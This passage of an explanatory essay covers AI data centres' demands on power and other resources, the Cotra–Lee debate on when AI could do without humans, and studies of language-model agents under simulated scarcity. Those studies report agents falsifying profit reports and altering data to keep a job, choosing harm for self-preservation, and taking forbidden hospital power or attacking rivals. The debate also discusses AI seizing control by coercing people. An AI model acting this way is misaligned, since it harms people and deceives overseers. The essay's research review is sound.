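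*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) follows American counties from 2010 to 2024 and finds that local generating capacity responds about three years after the first data centre arrives. Adding capacity has also become more expensive. Orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025, and *Data Center Resources*, from the Washington policy institute EESI, reports that the cost of building a new power plant has tripled since 2022.

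Some companies have stopped waiting for grid connections and are planning their own gas plants beside their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these by 2030, mostly in the United States. They may not save much time, because a site without grid backup needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and its owner has to queue for the same turbines as everyone else. In ecological terms, grid connections and the equipment they depend on are a limiting resource today, and probably will be for several years.

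### Water, land, memory and money

Data centres use little water on a world scale, though many people who live near them worry about it. The IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water that goes into generating their electricity and making their chips. Farms use thousands of times as much. Water can still run short in a dry town with one aquifer. Garimella notes that engineers can cut a data centre's use up to tenfold by circulating the same water in a closed loop. However, this takes more electricity, which is in shorter supply than water.

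Land is even less of a constraint. According to Darbro, the United States had 3,000 data centres in January 2026 and another 1,300 at some stage of construction, and 67% of planned sites are in rural areas. New Jersey's data centres have about seven million square feet (65 hectares) of floor space, roughly a third of the area of an average American farm. Developers do struggle to find land with a large power line nearby and neighbours who don't object.

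Memory chips are in much shorter supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips to move data quickly. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Phones and laptops use ordinary memory instead, but the same companies make both kinds and have to divide their factories between them. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. New factories take years to build, so supply can't grow quickly either.

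Capital is the only resource on this list whose supply could shrink within weeks. Capital spending by the largest technology companies, much of it on data centres, passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. They can no longer fund it all themselves, so they need lenders and shareholders to keep believing in the returns.

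### Do data centres raise household bills?

AI companies can raise the price households pay for electricity by competing with them for it, but they can also lower that price by sharing the cost of existing power plants and lines.

Suppose a utility sells a million megawatt-hours a year. Its fixed costs are $80 million a year and fuel costs $40 per megawatt-hour, so the average price is $120. A new data centre buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year. The utility has to run its less efficient plants more often, which raises the average fuel cost to $45, but the fixed costs fall to $64 per megawatt-hour. The price falls to $109. If the utility also has to build plants and lines that cost $40 million a year, the price rises to $141. The price would stay at $120 if the new fixed costs were $13.75 million a year.

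American researchers have tried to find out which effect is larger. Watten and colleagues, most of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies largely fund, compared states. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared utilities, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 42 utilities, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The New Jersey project that Garimella describes compared 22,834 ZIP codes in 24 states. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, modelled the wholesale markets where utilities buy their power in *Processing Power*.

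| Research | Years | Estimated effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, states | 2019–2024 | Household prices 6% lower |
| MIT, utilities | 2010–2024 | Household prices 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, utilities | 2020–2025 | Household prices $1.70 per megawatt-hour higher, about 4% of the total rise |
| New Jersey project, ZIP codes | 2014–2024 | $2.09 a month higher, or no effect once other factors are allowed for |
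| Dallas Fed, wholesale model | to 2025 | Wholesale prices 6.9% higher nationally and 15% higher in northern Virginia |

Companies like to build data centres where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute low prices to the data centres they had attracted. To avoid this, Watten and colleagues based the EPRI estimate on a 1947 map of planned interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables mostly run along interstate highways, so states that were due to get more highway under the plan later attracted more data centres, for reasons that have little to do with electricity prices today. The researchers found that doubling data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 4%.

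The method fails if the highway plan is linked to prices other than through data centres. For example, big states with long highways also tend to have room for cheap wind and solar power. The result held when the researchers accounted for new generation of each type, but highway length predicts data centres only moderately well. The MIT researchers found a rise of 5.6% at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives over much the same years, so a lot may depend on how each utility passes on its costs. Up to 2024, the average effect on households was probably a few per cent at most, and its direction is uncertain.

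PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available at peak times, and all its customers share the cost. In the auction for the year starting in June 2025, the price jumped from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. New Jersey's household bills rose by 17 to 20% on a single day in 2025. PJM's independent monitor attributed 63% of the increase in the auction price, or about $9.3 billion across the region, to demand from data centres. New Jersey has only 50 data centres, most of them older and built for banks and telecom companies, while Virginia has 552.

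The reassuring studies could miss an increase in bills that is spread across a whole region. If a data centre in Virginia raises bills equally throughout the region, comparing households near it with those farther away will show no effect. Most of the studies also cover nothing after 2024. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighbouring states and found none, but that estimate was imprecise. They caution that the benefit depends on the grid adding capacity affordably, and that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse it.

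Across the US, household electricity rates kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates*. Data centres are only part of the reason. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review, attributes the jump to a range of regional factors, not just growing demand. In California, for instance, wildfire costs had pushed prices up for years.

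Part of what households lose goes to power plants whose own costs haven't risen. Kay and colleagues estimate that these transfers make up about half of the extra money generators receive. When demand pushes up the market price, the owner of an old dam, for example, collects the higher price too. The cost of new lines is also unevenly shared. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) summarises research by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, who put the grid costs of data centre growth at $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centres paid 38% of this and residents paid most of the rest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share.

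### Power plants for Meta in Louisiana

People are fighting over such costs in rural north-eastern Louisiana, where Meta is building a data centre. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) puts the centre's power needs at 2.2 gigawatts, roughly twice New Orleans's peak use. The utility Entergy won the contract to supply it and proposed building three gas plants for about $3 billion.

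The argument was mostly about time, because Meta agreed to pay for 15 years and a gas plant usually runs for 30 or more. Consumer and environmental groups objected that if Meta left when its contract ended, or needed less power than it expected, Entergy's other customers would have to pay for plants that nobody needed. They also objected that those customers would share the roughly $550 million cost of a new transmission line. Entergy answered that Meta's payments would cover the plants during the contract and help with costs that other customers would otherwise bear alone. Louisiana's elected Public Service Commission approved the plan four to one in August 2025.

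Either side could turn out to be right. If demand in Louisiana keeps growing, other customers will get useful plants that Meta has half paid for. If AI companies find cheaper ways to compute, or go out of business, households will be left paying the debt. Regulators elsewhere have tried to limit this risk. WRI, an environmental research institute, notes that AEP Ohio now makes data centres pay for at least 85% of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less.

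The parties to this dispute were all people or organisations run by people. Unlike *P. caudatum*, the objectors could try to influence the outcome through a hearing and a vote, and Meta couldn't simply take the electricity.

### What people supply

Permission of this kind is one of the things AI gets only from people. About 70% of Americans say they oppose having a data centre near them. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited in a University of Florida article. At least 15 states have considered a moratorium, and New York passed the first statewide one. But Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that residents strongly supported.

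People also supply the money, as investors and customers, and a lot of physical work. Miners dig up high-purity quartz, which factories turn into silicon wafers and then into chips. Construction crews build the data centres, and technicians replace failed parts. Others operate the power plants, bring them fuel and repair power lines after storms. If all these workers stopped at once, most data centres would probably shut down within days, long before their chips wore out.

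AI's dependence on human thinking is shrinking much faster than its dependence on human physical work. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. A company that automates a programming task can run the same software on thousands of machines the next day. Automation of physical work can't spread that quickly. AI tools already monitor transformers and warn of failures, but a crew still has to drive out and replace them.

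### When could AI do without people?

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. That is an independence of 1 on the scale from the first section.

Such a population would first need robots to maintain the power plants and data centers that keep it running. It could then grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually it would need more hardware, and so its own mines, chip factories and construction sites. If people had never given them robots, even AI systems that knew how to run all of this might not be able to build any before the power failed.

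Cotra cares about when AI becomes self-sufficient because AI systems that killed everyone before then would also end their own existence. She doesn't think this dependence guarantees safety, since AI systems might take control of the world while they still need people for physical work, which they could manipulate or coerce people into doing. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

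Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that is far too soon. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee set out their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk.

### Hands and repairs

Lee's view comes from his reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they still haven't done so. He suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. Self-driving cars likewise handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, and the last 1% took far longer than people expected.

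He argues that humanoid robots have further to go. Dancing is fairly easy for them, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, and no robot hand has a sense of touch close to a human's. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and that the limit is more likely their brains than their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without changing their hands. Neither claims to be certain. Cotra would like to see whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, which would show whether the problem is knowledge or cost.

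Even if robots had good hands, there would have to be enough of them. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, output doubles every year and none wear out, there would be about 10 million after ten years. If output tripled instead, there would be nearly 100 million after nine. So Cotra's ten years are possible on this route if production grows very fast or fewer robots are enough.

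But robots do wear out. Lee imagines one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow fails. If each repair takes four hours, a technician can do ten a week, and 10 million robots would keep a million technicians busy. If the robots could repair each other at that speed, the work would take less than 3% of their time. Their self-sufficiency therefore depends less on how often they break than on whether they can do the repairs and make the spare parts. Frequent breakdowns matter more early on, because few companies will buy a robot that needs a technician every week.

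### Tacit knowledge and distant mines

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting on a particular machine prevents a particular fault.

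Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems may be able to learn it themselves by doing the job badly at first. She points out that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that chip makers have already automated most of the routine work. If he's right, the remaining workers are there to handle faults that no one foresaw, and their jobs will be the last to be automated.

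Chip factories are valuable enough to attract efforts to automate them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of other products that go into a data centre, where automation offers less gain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work together, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions from the same broad training. Lee expects companies to keep buying cheap specialised machines and hiring a person to load and fix them. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, he says, someone has to be there to do what the machines can't.

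If Lee is right, the share of work that machines do is a poor measure of their independence. A mine where robots do 99% of the work would soon stop producing if nobody could do the remaining 1%. Independence could therefore stay near zero through decades of automation and then rise quickly at the end.

Cotra also sees a way around most of these obstacles. A very capable AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop microscopic machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines would need no chip factories or Chilean mines. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find something similar, but that it might take decades. This possibility accounts for some of their disagreement, and counting robots won't resolve that part.

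The evidence on electricity gives Lee some support, since chips and data centres have been built much faster than the power plants they need. But that evidence shows how fast people build, and Cotra is forecasting a world in which AI does much of the building. Lee would forecast an earlier date if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair in the next few years, even with poor hands. Cotra would forecast a later one if robots of any kind failed to take over more of the work of making chips and generating power in that time.

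### How many people would AI still need?

AI may be able to do without most people long before it can do without everyone. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, an AI population that needs only a thousand people. These people would have no special skills and would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before it became self-sufficient, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles where machines get stuck are spread all over the world. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all of this work, with only thousands of people to help.

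She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted. She wants researchers to go through every step from mine to data centre, work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems, and repeat the count as automation spreads. The number matters because a thousand people are much easier to bribe or coerce than tens of millions in dozens of countries. If AI needed only a thousand people, a strike by everyone else wouldn't affect it.

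## How do AI agents with needs of their own behave when resources run short?

No AI population yet has to find its own resources, so researchers study the question in small simulated worlds, where each agent is a language model connected to a program. Each turn, the program gives the model a description of how much energy it has left, who is nearby and which actions it can take. The model picks an action, and the program works out the result. When an agent runs out of energy, the program stops requesting its moves, but the underlying model remains available to its other users.

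### Sharing a stock that grows back

The best-known of these worlds is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for one version, in which the agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. The stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents who take 10 units each leave 50, which grow back to 100, so they can fish for all 12 rounds and catch 120 units each. If they take 12 each, the lake holds 80 in the second round and 40 in the third, when they empty it, having caught only 32 each.

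Few of the models in GovSim kept the shared resource from collapsing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models survived more often. These results suggest the problem might fade as models improve.

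The pattern had not faded by July 2026, when *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each test, four copies of the same model each ran a site that had spare electricity by day and a shortage at night. They could draw on a shared reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours, which refilled fastest when half full. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see who had taken what.

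The four sites together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace at least that much, but overdrew it when it could replace at most 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round. In the 9.17 condition, early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace.

Restraint would have required only small cuts. The shortfall was 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, or about 0.46 for each site, out of a nightly demand of 10. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, because the agents were damaging their own future supply. Unlike Ostrom's farmers, they had no way to monitor or fine each other, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved under rules.

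*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested five agents that shared GovSim's simulated fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. In one setting, the fishery could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never passed them.

### More users than places

Some resources, such as charging stations or a wireless channel, can serve only so many users at once, even though they don't run down. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for between one and six places. In each round, every agent either tried to get in or held back, without knowing how many places or agents there were. If too many tried, the system overloaded.

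The models were tiny and old (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters), because Johnson wanted models that could run inside a car or a medical device. Each model forecast the next round's demand from a list of recent figures. Some agents mostly followed their forecast, and others mostly did the opposite.

Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, seven identical agents each decided at random whether to try for a place, with a probability equal to the ratio of places to agents. With one place, that probability was one in seven, so they would be expected to overload the system in about 26% of rounds. The most sophisticated population, which combined different models, dispositions that adapted to results, and a tendency to form groups, overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds when there was one place.

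The effect reversed when there were places for more than about half the agents. The sophisticated populations then almost never caused an overload and did better than the simple one. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. Agents with similar dispositions tend to act together, and the seven usually split into two groups of three with one left over. Three agents arriving together overload a resource with two places but not one with four.

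This comparison doesn't fully support the title. The coin-flipping agents had the ratio of places to agents built in, while the other agents never saw it, so they may have succeeded more because they had this information than because they were simple. However, Johnson reports that Mori and colleagues ran the same game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the more capable models again did worse.

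Johnson also stresses that some agents prospered while the system failed. With only one place available, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time in the population that formed groups. But an agent also counted as winning if it held back in a round that overloaded, and nearly all rounds overloaded. Most of these wins must have come from holding back, so they aren't evidence that a few agents were seizing the resource.

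### A battery and a hospital's electricity

The agents described so far harmed only each other. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), agents could also survive by harming people. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to last 13 turns. Each uses one unit of power a turn, and the researchers calculate that it needs 12.5 units in all. An agent can draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or 10 units at a time from the city grid, which never runs out. Each agent is told in its prompt that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that tapping it directly harms people, and that doing so is forbidden.

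In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. If each draws 2.5, all four survive. In the ample version, each starts with 30 units and needs nothing more. The table shows how many times the four agents tapped the grid in total, averaged over ten runs of each version.

| Model | Taps, ample power | Taps, scarce power | Agents surviving, scarce power |
|---|---|---|---|
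| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

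Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents almost never drew power from the grid, and more than half of them died, although the battery held enough energy to keep them all alive. Judging by the totals, these agents used up the whole battery but divided it so unevenly that some had more than they needed while others ran out.

Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly between ample and scarce power, though the change in one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, was tiny. Qwen 2.5 72B went from 19.7 taps with ample power to 31.3 under scarcity, which Mohammadi and Yavari present as scarcity weakening its ethics. But it tapped nearly two-thirds as often when every agent already had more than twice the power it needed. Even under scarcity, four taps, one per agent, would have kept everyone alive.

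Some agents seem to have misjudged what they needed. In turn 5, with at most nine turns left, one copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low." An agent that thinks it needs far more than it does will behave as if resources were scarce when they aren't, and giving it more may not help.

Agents could also give power to each other, but almost none did. In the scarce runs, eight of the eleven models never made a transfer. But the rules made giving awkward, because both agents had to be at the same table, walking there took a whole turn, and the prompt warned against wasting power on talk. The lack of gifts is therefore weaker evidence of how these models ranked their own survival than their taking power from the hospital.

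### Adding guilt

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to simulate a conscience in the two models that seemed to need it most, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. When an agent tapped the grid, the program raised a number named cortisol, after the stress hormone. While the number stayed high, the agent's next prompts included a statement that it felt strong guilt and had an impulse to put things right. A second signal indicated satisfaction after the agent cooperated.

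In the runs with scarce resources, Gemini's taps fell from 36.0 to 8.2 and Qwen's from 31.3 to 6.9. When the program also reminded agents of earlier guilt, the figures fell further, to 5.7 and 3.9. Some agents apologised, called meetings or offered power to the others. Guilt accounted for most of the reduction in tapping, since Gemini still tapped 33.1 times with only the satisfaction signal.

The signal came only after a tap, so it couldn't prevent the first one. Qwen's 3.9 taps are close to one for each of the four agents, as would happen if each took what it needed from the hospital and then stopped.

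The researchers also tried a simpler method, a fixed statement in the prompt that an agent feels guilty when it taps the grid. This worked nearly as well, cutting Gemini's taps to 8.5 and Qwen's to 20.8. Across the two models and three levels of power, the changing signal without memory clearly beat the fixed statement in only one of six cases, Qwen under scarcity. Some agents given the fixed statement planned to tap first and make amends later. Both methods tell the model in words what it feels and wants, so they are closer to instructions than to emotions.

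### Two agents and no food

The DECIDE-SIM prompt calls survival the agent's "primary goal", so agents that put survival first were partly following instructions. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) left this goal out of the prompt and explained only the rules of the simulated world, including that an agent without energy dies and that agents can share energy, reproduce, or "attack and kill" others for their energy. They based the world on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid.

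When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 16.7%, while the other six models never shared.

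All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had six trials, and GPT-4o's rate probably represents five attacks. Killing also gained the attacker very little. An agent that stands still uses one unit of energy a turn, so the other agent's energy could keep it going for at most 20 more turns, and no food would appear.

Masumori and Ikegami also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may have reflected a survival instinct rather than game-playing. The drop could equally mean that GPT-4o does whatever suits the kind of story it seems to be in. With only six trials with the added sentence and six without, a gap as wide as GPT-4o's would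 arise by chance about one time in twelve.

Another of their tests weakens the case for a survival instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure from across a zone of poison and warned that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went for the treasure in only a third of the trials, though they always fetched it when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed another agent for energy in half its trials of a different test. An animal that had evolved to survive would not do both, but a model might if it was doing what each prompt seemed to call for.

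In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a robot in a town with two humans, both played by GPT-4o. No new food would arrive until rescue came. The robot was one human's loyal servant, but its prompt also said that avoiding death was always the top priority, that food was a zero-sum game, and that it was possible to rob or steal. Each of the three started with 15 units of food and needed three a day to stay healthy.

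Five models each played the robot in three runs. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 ethical violations per run, nearly all of them spying, such as watching a human for chances to get extra food. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.67 and o4-mini 0.33, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo committed none. No robot stole food or hurt anyone. The robots starved within about one to three days on average, with more than half their food uneaten, so these runs provide little evidence about behaviour under scarcity.

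A second test created a real shortage. The robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other human had 100. The researchers recorded only the robot's plan for the first day. Ten plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. Ten plans by o4-mini contained two violations, both thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's plans contained none. When Chen and colleagues added an ethical instruction, the violations disappeared. People in the robot's position might well plan to steal too, so the thefts are less informative than how easily an instruction changed the plans.

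### Earning a living

An AI system that had to pay for its own computing would face real scarcity rather than a fictional one. Companies have let AI run small businesses, but without making it pay for its computing. In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, for example, a Claude model ran a small office shop at a loss, and Anthropic paid for its computing regardless of how the shop did.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) simulated something closer to earning a living in *MemeEconomy*. Agents choose internet memes to post and earn points, called karma, when a post does well. Some memes are harmful, containing slurs or false claims about a real person, for example. These often have the highest potential earnings, but moderators may remove them, as the prompt states. In the high-pressure version, agents that don't earn enough are eliminated from the market.

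All ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large and Qwen3-235B, chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The increase appeared in the first round and didn't grow as agents lost money, so they were responding to the rule rather than to hardship. Six of the ten models earned a lower return under pressure than without it.

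Sakib and colleagues then removed the agent's own stake by having it advise a client instead of investing for itself. In tests with three models, harmful choices became more common, by 9.1 points on average, even though the agents mentioned the harm more often in their reasoning. Harmful choices should have become rarer if agents had chosen harmful memes to save themselves. An AI system with no needs of its own can therefore do the same damage when it works for someone who wants to win.

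### Is it only role-play?

Language models have learned from many stories about people and robots fighting to stay alive, and they may continue one when given a prompt about starvation. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Survive at All Costs* how much a test's format can matter. They gave 20 models 1,000 scenes in which an AI could either behave ethically and risk shutdown or cause harm to save itself. The prompt asked for one line of thought to show the user and another to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of the visible answers and 92.7% of the hidden ones. A model asked to invent hidden thoughts may write a villain because the format suggests one. But Claude Opus 4.1 chose harm in only 2.9% of hidden answers in the same format, though it refused to choose in about a third of cases.

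Lu and colleagues also tested agents with real files. They had Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 manage a company's accounts, and warned them that they would lose the job after repeated losses. Every report was accurate in the two profitable years. In the third year of losses, the models reported a false profit in 40 to 80% of runs, and some also altered the raw data to match. There were only five runs per model, and the prompt had hinted that nobody might be checking. The agents may have been playing a part, but the company would still have had a false report.

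Role-play is therefore a good reason to doubt that these models want to live, but it gives little reason to expect them to behave well. It also makes the percentages hard to apply to other settings, since one added sentence can change them so much. The experiments best support a comparison between models. In the same world with the same prompt, some models took power from the hospital dozens of times and others almost never did, so a shared need for power did not by itself determine what they would do to get it.

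### Machines with bodily needs

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build machines with vulnerable bodies that the machines must keep within safe limits, as animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar. Biologists call this self-regulation homeostasis. The idea appeals partly because a machine with needs like ours might understand ours.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether such an understanding leads agents to help each other. They used agents that learn by trial and error instead of language models, so role-play isn't a concern. In the simplest world, two agents each have either high or low energy, and only one of them can reach food. Each turn, that agent either eats, which raises its own energy to high, or passes the food, which raises its partner's. An agent with high energy that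 gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten turns.

The possessor learns to reduce a quantity called its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. Some could only see the partner's energy, some only had half the partner's drive added to their own, some had both features, and some had neither.

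Possessors that only saw the partner's need almost never helped, and did no better than those that saw nothing. Possessors with the added drive kept both agents going for long periods. Those that had the drive but couldn't see the partner's need passed food almost indiscriminately. Those that had the drive and could see the need learned to pass food when the partner was low.

The stake rule explains why. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing the food lowers the partner's drive by 2.94 but leaves the possessor with a 10% chance of a 2.94 rise in its own, an expected rise of 0.29. If the possessor puts no weight on the partner's drive, passing only makes it worse off. With a weight of 0.5, the drop in the partner's drive is worth 1.47 to the possessor, five times the expected rise in its own. A possessor that sees the partner's energy can tell when help would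 be useful, but without that weight it has no reason to help.

Similar bodies made help more effective. In another version, the possessor had to work out its partner's energy from outward signs, like facial expressions. It learned to read these signs from its own, which worked because both agents expressed their states in the same way. Possessors that only observed their partner's energy this way kept the pair alive for about 350 turns. With the added drive, the pair lasted up to 2,812 turns on average if the possessor had learned to read the signs, and fewer than 1,200 if it had not.

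Yoshida and Man also built a world where the agents might need each other. Both could roam and gather food, but an agent that ran too low on energy couldn't move until the other fed it. Without the added drive, the agents still didn't learn to help. This is only weak evidence that mutual dependence doesn't lead to helping, because each agent had a disabling accident only about once in 2,000 turns, so they had little chance to learn that a living partner was useful.

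The main result follows almost directly from the scoring, because the researchers rewarded some possessors for their partner's welfare, and those possessors looked after it. The agents' bodily needs were the same in every condition, and only the weight on the partner's welfare made possessors help. That weight is alignment as defined earlier, and the designers had to add it themselves.

Giving a machine needs of its own can also work against the people it is supposed to help. When both agents are low, the one holding the food reduces its combined drive by 2.94 if it eats and by only 1.47 if it passes the food, so it eats first. In this world the partner only waits a turn, but if there were food for only one of them, the partner would go without. A machine that cared about the partner but had no hunger of its own would pass the food.

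## Would a growing AI population leave people more resources or fewer?

In most of these simulated worlds, the program set how much food or power there was, and the agents could do little except divide it. Real machines also produce things. If some of them built power stations, a large AI population could use a lot of electricity and still leave people with more of it. The effect on people depends on whether each additional machine adds more than it uses.

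### People and machines in one equation

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has a model of this. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats the two alike. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, writes total output as

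*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

*L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are how productive each is. *T* is any useful resource that nobody can make more of, such as land. People and machines divide the output. A population grows if its members get more than they need to sustain themselves and shrinks if they get less, so only some combinations of the two populations can last. Korinek calls the outer edge of these combinations the absorption frontier.

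In the simplest version, which he sets out in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), machines can do any work that people do:

*Y* = *T*^α (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α)

In a competitive market, α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is ½, *T* is 100, and each person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live. Without machines, the population settles at 100, because 100 people produce √(100 × 100) = 100 units, exactly what they need. Now suppose there are also machines that need 1 unit of output each. If a machine works only as well as a person, people and machines together still number 100, so every machine takes the place of one person. If a machine does the work of four people, more combinations of people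 and machines are possible.

| Machines | Total output | People it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 200 | 133 |
| 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 300 | 354 | 54 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 |

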